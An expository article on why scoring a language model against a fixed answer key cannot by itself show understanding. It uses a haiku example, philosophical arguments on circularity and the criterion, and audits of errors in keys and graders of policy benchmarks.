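# Circularity in evaluating a model's understanding against a fixed answer key

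## From a concept to a benchmark score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what a model can do and to compare it with other models. Its reference answers are called the answer key, or key. Many benchmarks test whether a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt) understands some concept, such as a figure of speech or an equilibrium in game theory. Whoever wrote the key had to apply the concept being tested. The score measures how closely the model agrees with the key, so treating it as a measure of understanding assumes that the key is correct. The worry about circularity starts with this assumption and raises two questions that people easily confuse: whether the key is correct, and whether a model that matches a correct key has understood anything.

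### One item from start to finish

Consider whether a short poem is a haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the haiku as a running example in its theory of what benchmarks can show, and includes it among the 32 concepts in its own benchmark.

A benchmark starts with a person who holds a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues, for example, define a haiku, in abbreviated form, as a three-line poem with a 5-7-5 syllable structure. The person then writes or collects items, each of which is one question or task. An item might ask whether this poem is a haiku: "Cold rain on the pond / a heron lifts one grey foot / and puts it back down". For their literary concepts, Mancoridis and colleagues wrote some examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions recent enough to postdate every model's training data. They made ten items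 for each literary concept, five true instances and five false ones, and recorded the answer to each item.

The model then receives the poem, is asked whether it is a true instance of a haiku, and replies in text. A grader, in this case a program, compares the yes or no in the reply with the recorded answer. The team excluded replies that lacked the requested format. The score is the fraction of replies that match, so nine matches out of ten give 0.9. Finally, somebody takes the 0.9 to mean that the model more or less understands what a haiku is, usually without considering the ten poems or the person who judged them.

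Some notation makes the steps exact. Let X be the set of all cases the concept might apply to, here all short poems. Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as any function that takes a case in X and returns 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. They assume that exactly one interpretation is correct, and they write it f*. Two more functions complete the set:

- k is the key. It gives the recorded answer for each item, and it covers only the items in the benchmark.
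- m is the model's interpretation. It gives the verdict that the model's reply on a case amounts to.

The function m idealises a little, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions and the evaluator has to settle how a paragraph of text becomes a 1 or a 0. For a benchmark with n items, then:

Score = (number of items x on which m(x) = k(x)) / n

Claim: m(x) = f*(x) for every case x in X

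The claim also sets a working definition of "understanding" as applying a concept correctly across cases, including new ones. Some philosophers require more, such as grasping why a case falls under the concept. In their view, sorting haiku from other poems without error would not amount to understanding if the sorter did not grasp why each poem was or wasn't a haiku.

### Two gaps between the score and the claim

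The score measures how often a model agrees with the key, k, but the claim about understanding concerns its agreement with the correct interpretation, f*. An evaluator who infers the claim from the score therefore makes two assumptions. The first is that the key is adequate, meaning that k agrees with f* on every item in the benchmark. An item on which they differ, or on which no single answer is correct, is a key error. The second is that the model's agreement with f* on the chosen items extends to all the other cases in X, which may be false because a model can match f* on ten poems and differ from it on the eleventh.

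Either gap can cause trouble without the other. Haiku can illustrate this, but a better definition than a syllable count helps. The Haiku Society of America's *Definitions of Haiku & Related Terms* (2004) describes a haiku as a short poem that uses images to convey an experience of nature or the season, linked to the human condition. Most haiku in English have seventeen syllables or fewer, and poets today use varied line lengths. In 1973, the Society's committee had already complained that uninformed people took the haiku for a fixed form like the sonnet. It pointed out that about 5% of classical Japanese haiku depart from the norm of seventeen sounds, and that Japanese readers distinguish the haiku from the senryu, which has the same form but different content. A senryu is about human foibles and is usually funny. So the 5-7-5 pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for a haiku.

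The poem "First frost / the dog's water bowl / rings like a bell" has eleven syllables, so it fails a syllable rule but meets the Society's definition. "My boss reads aloud / the slide we are all reading / and asks what we think" is 5-7-5, but it is a senryu rather than a haiku. Suppose the Society is right about f*, and a model only counts lines and syllables.

Suppose this model takes a ten-item benchmark whose key-writer also counted syllables. Two of the items are short haiku like the frost poem, and the key wrongly marks both as 0. The syllable counter scores ten out of ten, while a model whose interpretation is f*, and which is therefore right about every poem, scores eight. The choice of poems is sound, since it includes the cases that distinguish the two models. The error is in the key, so adding a thousand poems marked by the same rule would not correct it.

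A careful member of the Society might write the key for a different benchmark, using five haiku that all happen to be 5-7-5 and, as false instances, five limericks and ballad stanzas. Her key would agree with f* on all ten items. The syllable counter would again get ten out of ten, though it would still classify the poem about the boss as a haiku. The key has no errors to correct; the counter gets a perfect score because the benchmark includes neither a senryu nor a short haiku.

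The example relies on the authority of the Haiku Society of America, which somebody who learned the 5-7-5 rule at school may not accept. The Society's own definition has changed. Its 1970s version still described the English haiku as usually written in lines of five, seven and five syllables, while the 2004 version leaves the count to the notes. The Society also recognises borderline poems that seem like a haiku or a senryu depending on how the reader takes them. A function that must return 1 or 0 oversimplifies those poems, and either answer in the key would be a key error.

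Statistics can partly justify generalizing from the test items to other cases. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) treat a benchmark score as the average distance between predictions and labels over the evaluation data. They list three conditions that together justify using this average to estimate performance on unseen data: the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Ten hand-picked poems are not random draws, and ten is a small sample. Even if the poems were drawn at random, a model that agrees with the key on 80% of such poems would have about an 11% chance of matching it on all ten.

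When the conditions do hold, the score still estimates agreement with the labels, on cases from the same source that are labelled in the same way. Systematic mistakes in the labels carry over into the estimate, so a larger sample doesn't reduce the gap between k and f*. Cases from elsewhere need separate arguments, which Freiesleben and Zezulka split into two further steps, one from the benchmark to other benchmarks for the same task and another from benchmarks to the task itself.

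Models can score much lower on new data, even when it closely resembles the old. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that was long the main benchmark in computer vision. When researchers rebuilt it by imitating the original collection process, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, though their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two collections were made. If scores fall that much even after careful imitation, a claim about all images, or all poems, needs better support than a high score on one set. Exam-writers can use few questions because they can rely on keystone sets, small sets of items that no human who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly, but that guarantee applies only to humans.

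### Where the reference answers come from

Machine-learning researchers usually call the reference answers ground truth, a term from remote sensing, where it meant measurements made directly on the ground rather than interpretations of images taken from far away. The name suggests that the answers already existed and only had to be collected. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth instead results from a series of choices about what to observe and where, which features to record, who defines the possible labels, and who applies them. Different choices would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They describe four common ways of producing ground truth.

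**Direct measurement** involves choices too, though it seems to involve the fewest. Scientists cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars defined a crater as fresh if they had one image of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. Under this definition, a recent crater that no earlier image covers probably counts as not fresh, whatever it looks like.

**Expert interpretation** is the usual source of labels when labeling takes skill. A widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with labels that go back to a field guide. The people who prepared it classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and no record survives of which ones those were. This policy is sensible for foragers but less suitable for an answer key, because some mushrooms are labeled "poisonous" only because nobody knew whether they were edible. Experts also disagree with one another, and Högberg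 and colleagues note that a radiologist may read the same image differently on a second look. Mancoridis and colleagues relied on experts for the psychological biases in their benchmark. Three psychologists judged whether a given bias was present in a post from an internet forum, and the majority answer went into the key.

**Crowd consensus** replaces the expert with many lay people. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet. At least ten looked at each image, and the makers removed images on which the workers could not agree. This improves the key by removing many careless labels, but it also narrows the set of items by removing hard cases. Workers can also disagree because a concept is vague or because several labels apply to an image. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, although the key allows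 only one per image.

With **synthetic data**, researchers know the answer because they put it there. In one study, researchers inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans and tested whether networks and people could find them. The researchers knew for certain where each nodule was, but how closely the artificial nodules resemble real ones affects which cases the result covers.

Högberg and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of labels affected the score. By their account, investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types, to help choose a landing site for a rover, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser classes, and a newly trained classifier reached 92%. An earlier report from the Mars project, *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme, Woods and colleagues,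 2020), instead gives 74.15% and 92.33% as two scores for the final run of one model, first on the full list of classes and then on the grouped ones. It also gives the scores as mean intersection over union, not accuracy. This measure is the area that both the model and the human labellers assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes.

By the project's own account, the gain of 18 percentage points came from a coarser answer key rather than a better model. Most of the model's confusions had been between similar terrains, many of which blend into each other on the ground, and grouping those terrains turned the confusions into matches. Högberg and colleagues argue that the right ground truth depends on its use, since mission planners may need all 14 terrain classes or only 5.

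The Mars case supports part of Högberg and colleagues' thesis better than the rest. The labels are not arbitrary just because people chose the classes. Once the five classes are settled, calling a boulder field a ripple is a mistake. But the case does show that f* is undefined until somebody fixes the concept. Correct labeling with fourteen classes is a different function from correct labeling with five, and an answer key can be adequate for one and useless for the other. Högberg and colleagues also want to drop the assumption that a truth exists independently of the labeling. That is harder to reconcile with the single correct interpretation that Mancoridis and colleagues assume, but f* depends on the choice of classes even if we keep the assumption.

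### Construct validity

Social scientists faced these problems in tests of intelligence and personality long before language models existed. They call what a test is meant to measure a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named concept or ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

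One classic kind of evidence that a benchmark measures a particular ability is convergence. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. Another is discrimination, which means that scores on benchmarks of the same ability should correlate more strongly than scores on benchmarks of different abilities. Both kinds of evidence come from comparing scores, which limits their use for checking an answer key. If the keys to two haiku benchmarks were both written by counting syllables, their scores would agree very well even if syllable counting were a poor way to identify haiku.

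Theorists disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to an interpretation of its scores. On the first account, a test is valid if the construct causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow the second account, though the two may well be compatible. The second is more useful for a benchmark with a fixed key, because the same score can support one interpretation but not another. The syllable counter's score of ten out of ten is decent evidence that it can count syllables in English verse. To interpret the same score as understanding of the haiku, an evaluator would need reason to think that the key was right and that the ten poems covered the cases a model could get wrong.

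## Why a benchmark cannot certify its own key

An evaluator who takes a high score as a sign of understanding needs some reason to think that the key is right. The following argument concludes that test results do not provide enough reason, even if the key's author can reproduce all of its answers or a checker with an excellent score on an earlier test approves it.

1. A score is evidence that a model understands a concept only if there is reason to think the key correct.
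2. The score cannot supply that reason, because the evaluator computes it by treating the key as correct.
3. Any other reason comes from a judge who applies the concept to the items.
4. The judge's verdict counts only if there is reason to trust the judge on that concept.
5. If that reason is the judge's own score on a test with a key, the score is evidence only if there is reason to think that key correct, which is premise 1 again.

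Conclusion: tests against keys cannot by themselves establish key adequacy.

Suppose the makers of a haiku benchmark hire an editor to check their ten answers. They trust her because she once scored 96% on a set of labelled poems that a magazine uses to screen its readers. If the person who labelled those poems was hired for scoring well on a still older set, the makers are relying on two earlier tests and still have no reason to think that any of the three keys is right.

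### When the author takes the test

In the simplest case, the person who wrote the haiku key takes her own benchmark without having changed her mind about any poem. Her answers are the recorded answers, so m(x) = k(x) on every item and she scores n/n, or 100%.

An author graded against her own answer key would get 100% whatever answers she had recorded. Yes-or-no verdicts on ten poems allow 2^10 = 1,024 different keys. If each poem has one correct verdict, only one of these keys is entirely right. An author who had all ten verdicts backwards would still score 100%, and a reader with perfect judgement would score zero against her key.

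Her perfect score is no evidence that the key is correct. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and here the probability of a perfect score is 1 whether the key is correct or faulty. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after an observation, therefore leaves the probability that the key is correct unchanged. Somebody who thought it 60% likely before the test should still think it 60% likely afterwards.

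A benchmark author doesn't always agree with her own key. If she rereads a poem after a month and reverses her verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong (assuming the poem has a single right answer), so she learns that her key may contain an error. She can't learn this from her score, which falls to 90% because the new verdict is marked as a mistake even if it is the better one.

### What fixing the key adds

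The formula for the score counts agreements between two lists of answers, and it gives the same number if the lists change places. Nine matches out of ten would serve just as well as the key's score against the model. The number becomes a mark for the model only because the evaluator decided, before the test, which list would be the authority. Fixing the key means keeping to that decision whatever the answers turn out to be. For an item with one right answer out of two, there are four possibilities:

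| Model's answer | Recorded answer | Entry in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Match |
| Wrong | Wrong | Match |
| Right | Wrong | Model's error |
| Wrong | Right | Model's error |

An evaluator who sees only whether a model's answers match the key cannot tell whether a matching answer is right or wrong, or whether a mismatch comes from the model's mistake or the key's. The scoring never records an error in the key, so such an error can only lower a model's score or go unnoticed.

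Evaluators have good reason to accept a fixed key, because it keeps scores comparable. If they changed the key whenever a model disagreed with it, different models would be scored against different keys, and a model that argued persuasively could raise its own score. The benchmark's owners can still correct the key between versions, but they base those corrections on something other than the score.

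### Older versions of the problem

The argument goes back at least to Sextus Empiricus, who set down the methods of the Greek sceptics in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably in the second or third century CE. His standard response to any dispute is to ask what will decide it. Suppose the dispute is about things we perceive with the senses. If another perceived thing decides it, that thing needs confirmation from a further one, and so on without end. If an object of thought decides it, and that object needs the senses to confirm it, the reasoning is circular. If a disputant assumes a starting point without proof, the sceptic is equally entitled to assume the opposite.

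Later philosophers reduced this to a trilemma, in which a justification is circular, regresses forever, or stops at something nobody has justified. Hans Albert named it the Münchhausen trilemma in 1968, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A dispute over a haiku key can take any of these forms. Under a syllable-counting key, the short poem about the first frost is not a haiku. The key's defenders might justify that answer by a second key, which then needs a third. They might appeal to a panel whose members qualified by scoring well on the first key, which is circular. Or they might stop at the key author's word, even though another author can assert the opposite.

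Sextus adds that if assuming things helps to prove anything, one might as well assume the point in question. By that reasoning, evaluators who assume their key is correct could skip the test and assume that the model understands haiku. But assuming the key doesn't tell them whether the model's answers match it. They still need the test to find that out, though the result gives them no more reason to trust the key.

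Sextus would not have called the key wrong either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the Pyrrhonian sceptic opposes every argument with an equal one and so comes to suspend judgement. Sextus grants that honey appears sweet and doubts only whether it really is. He also lives by appearances, customs and the practical arts. Such a sceptic could run benchmarks, provided that he reported only agreement with the key and claimed nothing about haiku.

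Philosophers now call this difficulty the problem of the criterion. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) divides it into two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it. We seem unable to answer either without first answering the other. To sort good apples from bad, we need a test, and to check the test, we need apples we already know are good. The sceptic concludes that nobody can answer either question. A "methodist", in Chisholm's sense, starts from a general test and uses it to decide the cases. A "particularist" starts from cases he is sure of and fits the test to them.

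Methodists and particularists both write answer keys. An author who begins with the 5-7-5 rule and marks every poem by it is a methodist, and Chisholm's two objections to the empiricists Locke and Hume apply to her. Her rule is sweeping, yet she gives no reason for choosing it over another. It also rejects good haiku along with bad ones, including the frost poem and some classical Japanese haiku. A particularist would keep those poems and drop the rule. Chisholm sides with the particularists, but he admits that anyone who answers the problem begs the question against the rival answers. He thinks the sceptic does so too, and that we do know many things.

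Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines this kind of circle through an argument for the reliability of sense perception from its track record. You believe there is a goldfinch outside the window, I look and see one, and I record a success. After many such cases I find that, say, 97% of the beliefs were true, and I conclude that perception is reliable. But I could accept the premises only by trusting perception. A photograph wouldn't help, because somebody would have to look at it. Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when one could accept its evidence for a source's reliability only by relying on that source. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises.

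By this definition, benchmarking becomes circular when someone uses a model's score as a reason to trust the answer key that produced it. For example, someone might argue that a benchmark must be sound because the best models do so well on it, when their high scores on that benchmark are the only reason for calling them the best. Grading a model with a key is no more circular than measuring a table with a ruler, although both results depend on the instrument.

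Jonathan Vogel described the same fault on a smaller scale in 2000. In a version by the philosopher Titelbaum, a driver named Roxanne forms beliefs about her petrol tank by reading the gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. When it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right on this occasion. She repeats this daily until she has a long, flawless record of matches, from which she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

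A benchmark's author bootstraps if she reads in the key that the answer to item 4 is 1, concludes that poem 4 is a haiku, and counts this as a success for the key. This procedure would give her no evidence that the key is accurate, even if every answer in it were right. In Vogel's example, the gauge's readings are all correct and Roxanne truly concludes that the gauge is reliable, but she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

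### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 says that a score is evidence only if there is some reason, though not necessarily proof, to think the key correct. The premise holds if "evidence" means something an evaluator can offer to other people, which a score has to be. An evaluator with no reason to trust the key cannot tell them why a match should count as a success, even if the key happens to be right. In that case a high score does correspond to agreement with f* on those items, whether or not anyone knows it, just as the needle on Roxanne's gauge corresponds to the petrol level on days when she has no idea that it does. One might therefore doubt premise 1, but only by using "evidence" in a sense that doesn't require the evaluator to be able to justify the score to others.

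Answers to a benchmark can give people reason to doubt its key, but only together with a belief about whoever gave them. If the editor of a haiku journal scored four out of ten, most people would rightly suspect the key, because they already know something about the editor. They would doubt a stranger who got the same score. Patterns in the answers of many models can also point to suspect items, given some assumption about how the models go wrong. These cases are consistent with premise 2, that the score cannot supply the reason, because the score does not contain the belief about whoever gave the answers.

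Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. It traces every other reason to a judge who applies the concept, but some checks can be made without applying it. If people fall ill after eating a species that a mushroom key marks as edible, we have reason to doubt the key, and a doctor can establish that they are ill without being able to tell one mushroom from another. The sceptic can answer that somebody still has to decide that illness is the right thing to look for and rule out other causes, such as the cream sauce served with the mushrooms. Sociologists of science call a related difficulty the experimenters' regress.

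The answer is correct, but it weakens the sceptic's case. Deciding that "poisonous" has to do with illness requires much less knowledge than classifying mushrooms by sight, and a botanist's confusion of two species in the key will not lead the doctor to make the matching mistake. Premise 3 is therefore false as stated. In a defensible version, every other reason would trace back either to a judge who applies the concept or to a check that somebody has judged relevant. This changes little for the haiku, since there is no symptom that only haiku produce.

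Premise 4, that a judge's verdict counts only if there is reason to trust the judge, conflicts with a large body of philosophy. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* summarises Alvin Goldman's classic 1979 version of this theory as requiring only that a person use a reliable method. On this view, an experienced editor who sorts poems well would have justified beliefs about them before anyone had tested her.

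Alston reaches a similar result with a regress argument. Suppose that seeing a tree cannot justify my belief that the tree is there unless I also have a justified belief that sight is reliable. Then it is hard to see why sight and that second belief together should be enough. By the same reasoning, I would need a third belief, that this combination is reliable, and then a fourth. Alston asks why, if some condition has to be sufficient without a further belief about its reliability, it could not be the first one. He concludes that a perceptual belief can be justified as long as it arises from experience in the usual way and there are no overriding reasons against it. Many philosophers accept some such principle for perception, and a defender of benchmarks could propose one for expert judgement.

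The sceptic has two replies. The better one is that default trust gives way to overriding reasons, and disagreement among apparently competent people can be such a reason. This disagreement tends to concentrate on the items where a key most needs support. Nobody disputes that a limerick is not a haiku, but a teacher who learned the 5-7-5 rule and a member of the Haiku Society of America confidently give opposite verdicts on the frost poem, and we cannot trust both by default. The other reply is that perception has a stronger claim to default trust than an editor does. Alston thinks it plausible that any cogent argument for the reliability of perception must draw on perception, so we have nothing else to start from. We usually do have other evidence about an editor, and it seems odd to rely on default trust when we could check that evidence.

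The other reply uses Alston's distinction between being justified in a belief and justifying it by argument. The editor may be justified in a belief that no one has justified by argument. But Alston accepts that an epistemically circular argument cannot rationally convince someone who does not already rely on the source even in practice. A published score is meant to convince strangers, including people who doubt the key, and they need more than a judge whose reliability no one has shown, even if she is right.

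Rejecting premise 4 also creates a problem, which Vogel invented Roxanne to illustrate. If a reliable gauge gives her justified beliefs about the tank, each step in her reasoning looks permissible, and she ends up with a justified belief that the gauge is reliable without ever having checked it independently. The philosopher Stewart Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge. One could block her reasoning with a principle Cohen formulated in 2002, that a source gives someone knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable. But *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* points out that anyone who accepts this principle faces a version of the problem of the criterion. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) grants that using a method to certify itself seems deeply wrong, but asks why a legitimate method should be unable to do it.

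Even on Alston's view, someone who writes an answer key cannot certify it with her own perfect score. Suppose she is a good judge of haiku and her verdicts on ten poems are justified by default. Alston would let her argue from many correct verdicts to her general reliability. But the claim that her key is adequate concerns only these ten poems, and whatever justifies her verdicts already justifies the ten answers. Alston requires that an argument be able to give its conclusion justification it might otherwise lack, and the perfect score adds none. If she is 95% sure of each verdict and her errors are independent, she should be about 60% sure that the whole key is right (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), both before and after taking the test.

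Premise 5 covers the case where the reason to trust the judge is a score on another test with a key. It is hard to fault as a conditional, but trust often rests on something else. Mancoridis and colleagues, for instance, relied on psychologists for part of their key. A psychologist's standing comes partly from written exams marked against a key, and partly from supervised work in which colleagues saw how she handled real people. She can also give her reasons. An editor who calls the poem about the boss reading slides aloud a senryu can point to the joke at the boss's expense and the absence of any season, and the reader can reread the poem with that in mind.

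A sceptic will ask why anyone should trust the reader who judges these reasons convincing. Chisholm's particularism seems to me the right answer, though it won't persuade anyone who rejects it. People eventually reach cases they are surer of than any argument against them. For example, they are sure that a limerick isn't a haiku, and no examination result makes that more certain.

A key that contains only cases obvious to everybody is easy to defend, but a model can often get such cases right with a crude rule, as the syllable counter did. The items that would reveal such a rule are obvious only to people who can already tell a haiku from a senryu. A benchmark's makers therefore have to rely on trained judgement for many of the items that make the test useful.

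### What the argument establishes

The objections to premises 3, 4 and 5 partly succeed, but each relies on something other than a test against a key: an illness, an editor's unexamined competence, or a set of reasons that a reader can follow. They do not refute the conclusion, which is only that tests against keys cannot by themselves establish that a key is adequate. A chain made up only of such tests must still loop, continue forever, or stop at a key that no test in the chain supports.

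The argument does not rule out knowing that a key is right. To rule that out, a sceptic would have to show either that nobody ever has any reason to trust a judge except a score, which is false, or that a source supports no belief until someone has vindicated it, which leads to the regress that Alston describes. The sceptic's conclusion would also apply to the answer key to a multiplication test. We know that 17 × 24 is 408, and anyone who doubts it can add up twenty-four seventeens. A philosophical argument that implies that we cannot know this has probably gone wrong somewhere. Nor does the argument show that any particular key is likely to be faulty, since none of its five premises concerns how often authors make mistakes.

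On Alston's account, nobody can justify everything at once. He compares justification to tying things down with rope. We can fasten any single belief as securely as we like, but we can't also fasten every rope that holds another rope. Researchers can still hold a key fixed while they compare models, and later hold an expert's judgement fixed while they examine the key, as long as they don't present comparing models as a substitute for examining the key. How much that examination achieves varies from item to item. It will settle the limericks quickly, but it may never settle the frost poem to the teacher's satisfaction.

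## How the key depends on the concept being tested

A person falling ill can reveal a mistake in a mushroom key, but nothing comparable would settle the argument over the frost poem. Whether a key can be wrong, and who could show it, depends on what makes an answer correct. Answer keys fall into four kinds on that basis.

| Kind of key | What makes an answer correct | Can the key be wrong? | Who could show it? |
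|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated | A rule, policy or definition that somebody laid down | Yes, if its author misapplied the rule | Anyone who can follow the rule |
| Factual | The world, or a proof | Yes | Anyone who can measure, look up or check the answer |
| Judged | Competent people's verdicts, either as evidence or as what makes the answer correct | Yes, if the verdicts are evidence; otherwise only through a bad sample or a miscount | A better-placed judge, or a larger sample |
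| Contested | One version of a concept that has serious rivals | Yes, by the standards of that version | Someone who knows that version; no agreed test decides between versions |

The same word can require different kinds of key. "Haiku" is stipulated for a teacher who announces that in her class it means a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, judged for an editor choosing poems, and contested when the two argue about which poems deserve the name.

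### Stipulated keys

The extreme case of stipulation is a standard of measurement. From 1889 to 1960 the metre was defined as the length of a particular metal bar kept outside Paris. In §50 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that this bar is the one thing of which we can say neither that it is a metre long nor that it isn't. He attributed this to the bar's role in measuring, not to any strange property. People used the bar to check other things, so laying a ruler beside it would have tested the ruler.

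Saul Kripke replied in *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, that Wittgenstein must be wrong, because if the bar is 39.37 inches long, it is a metre long. On Kripke's account, the definition uses the bar to pick out a certain length. The bar might not have had that length, since somebody could have heated it beforehand. So it is a contingent truth that the bar was a metre long, though whoever gave the definition knew it without measuring anything.

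The two views have much the same implications for an answer key, because neither lets a measurement show that the bar was the wrong length when people adopted it as the standard. Suppose a benchmark defines "haiku" as whatever its key marks 1. Then k and f* agree by definition, so no one can find an error in the key. But a score on that benchmark gives us no information about haiku as the Haiku Society or anyone else understands them.

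Hardly any benchmark has a key of that sort. More often, somebody sets a rule and a person or program works out the answers from it, so the key may not match the rule. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) compared keys with the rules behind them in nine public benchmarks that give a model a written policy and a case and ask for a decision, such as how much tax somebody owes. They traced reference answers back to the policy text, reran the programs that had produced them, searched for identical inputs with different answers, and fed made-up replies to the graders. To measure the effect on scores, they regraded the same responses from three models after correcting one component at a time.

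One of the nine, RuleArena Tax, has 300 cases. On one line of the tax form, the filer subtracts credits from tax and enters zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192. The program that computed the key carries −$1,090 forward instead of zero and computes a refund of $387. A model that follows the form answers that the person owes $703, and the grader marks it wrong. When Xiao and Cai corrected this error, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed. Accepted answers rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna, and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. Of the 61 newly accepted responses, 48 had explicitly applied the rule that the program left out.

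Rerunning the program would not have exposed this mistake, because the program would have made it again. The released code for OpenExempt, a benchmark about how much property a debtor can keep from creditors, likewise reproduced the published answers, including some that contradict each other. For one car, the key gives $4,450 as the most that a certain provision can protect, but elsewhere it protects the car's full $8,200 value under the same provision. Both answers can't be right, but we can't tell from the contradiction which one is wrong. Xiao and Cai found 38 such conflicts across 33 of 100 records.

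In other cases the trouble goes deeper than a wrong answer:

- In DeonticBench, a reference program reaches the right total for a woman's tax exemptions, $4,000, by counting her dependent father twice and leaving her out. The answer is correct only because two mistakes cancel.
- In RuleArena Airline, the rules don't settle which of a passenger's bags get the free allowance. One First-class trip costs $1,019 on one allocation and $949 on another. The key has the cheaper figure, which any passenger would prefer, but the task never asks for the lowest cost. An instruction to minimise it would remove the ambiguity by changing the question.
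- In PolicyGuardBench, 279 groups of identical inputs carry conflicting labels. In the stricter version's test set, a model that always answers the same input in the same way must disagree with at least 61 of 11,545 labels, whatever it knows about the policies.

The PolicyGuardBench key is not a function, as k is, because it assigns both 1 and 0 to the same case. Xiao and Cai do not count these 61 as wrong labels, because the inputs are summaries and may leave out details that distinguished the original cases.

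Their largest change in scores came from fixing the grader, not the key. The grader for a tax task in LegalBench deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. After they corrected this and a smaller fault in how it handled zeros, the number of accepted answers for each of the three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with the same key and responses. Someone who saw only the original scores would probably have concluded that the models were bad at the task.

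Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect, had language models help with the reading, and used no experts in tax or law, so their counts are not an error rate for policy benchmarks in general. But a reader can confirm the missing zero by working through the form by hand. A stipulated key has the advantage that checkers don't have to share anyone's trained sense of the concept, though they do have to read the whole rule. In the basketball part of RuleArena, for example, two limits on pay rises seem to conflict, but the policy excludes the kind of contract in question from the higher limit.

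### Factual keys

In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a livestock competition in which hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 lb, and the ox weighed 1,198 lb. Statisticians draw the lesson that crowds can be wise, but Kucharski points out in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* that the ox had a weight anyone could verify, so weighing it would have revealed if the crowd was wrong by 200 lb.

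A factual key can contain ordinary errors. A popular machine learning exercise is to train a model to predict which passengers survived the *Titanic*. If the passenger list recorded a woman as drowned, a letter she posted in 1920 would prove the list wrong, however many historians agreed with it. Compiling such a key takes hardly any judgement about what "survived" means, so the key depends very little on its author's grasp of the concept.

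The key again depends on a person's judgment when the wording is open to interpretation, as with the terrain classes on Mars. This can happen even in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the benchmark question.

### Judged keys

In 2020 a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon published GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments with labels from a list of 28 emotion categories. Five people labelled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and Kucharski recounts that no two gave the same answer. One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third approval and desire, a fourth admiration, and the fifth gratitude. The team kept a label if at least two raters had chosen it, so the key lists only "approval", which three of the five people did not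 choose.

Whether "approval" is correct depends on what the label is meant to describe. If it describes what the commenter felt, the five readers' verdicts are evidence of that feeling, and the commenter could overrule them all. If it describes how readers take the comment, their verdicts make the label correct, and the commenter has no special authority. The key could then be wrong only because five readers were too few, they were the wrong people, or somebody miscounted. It is often unclear which of these a benchmark with "emotion" in its title measures, and its makers can in effect choose one by how they combine labels, without stating the choice.

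Voting suits a concept with one right answer per item. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than any single rater. Shared mistakes also make the majority less reliable. If three of the five raters learned the 5-7-5 rule at school, the majority will reject the frost poem as a haiku, and adding raters from the same schools won't change that. If raters' verdicts instead determine which answers are correct, voting lets the largest group define the concept, and everyone outvoted is wrong by definition.

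GoEmotions used a weaker threshold than a majority, which produces odd results when the raters take the test. F1, a common measure, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both extra and missing labels. On the September comment, the two people who chose approval each get 0.67, because each also chose something else. The other three get zero, even though the key was made partly from their answers. Across the collection, the team's model scored 0.46, better than 87% of the raters. Kucharski thinks the model had learned, at best, the rule for combining labels. That seems right, and it makes "better than most humans" a misleading description of the result.

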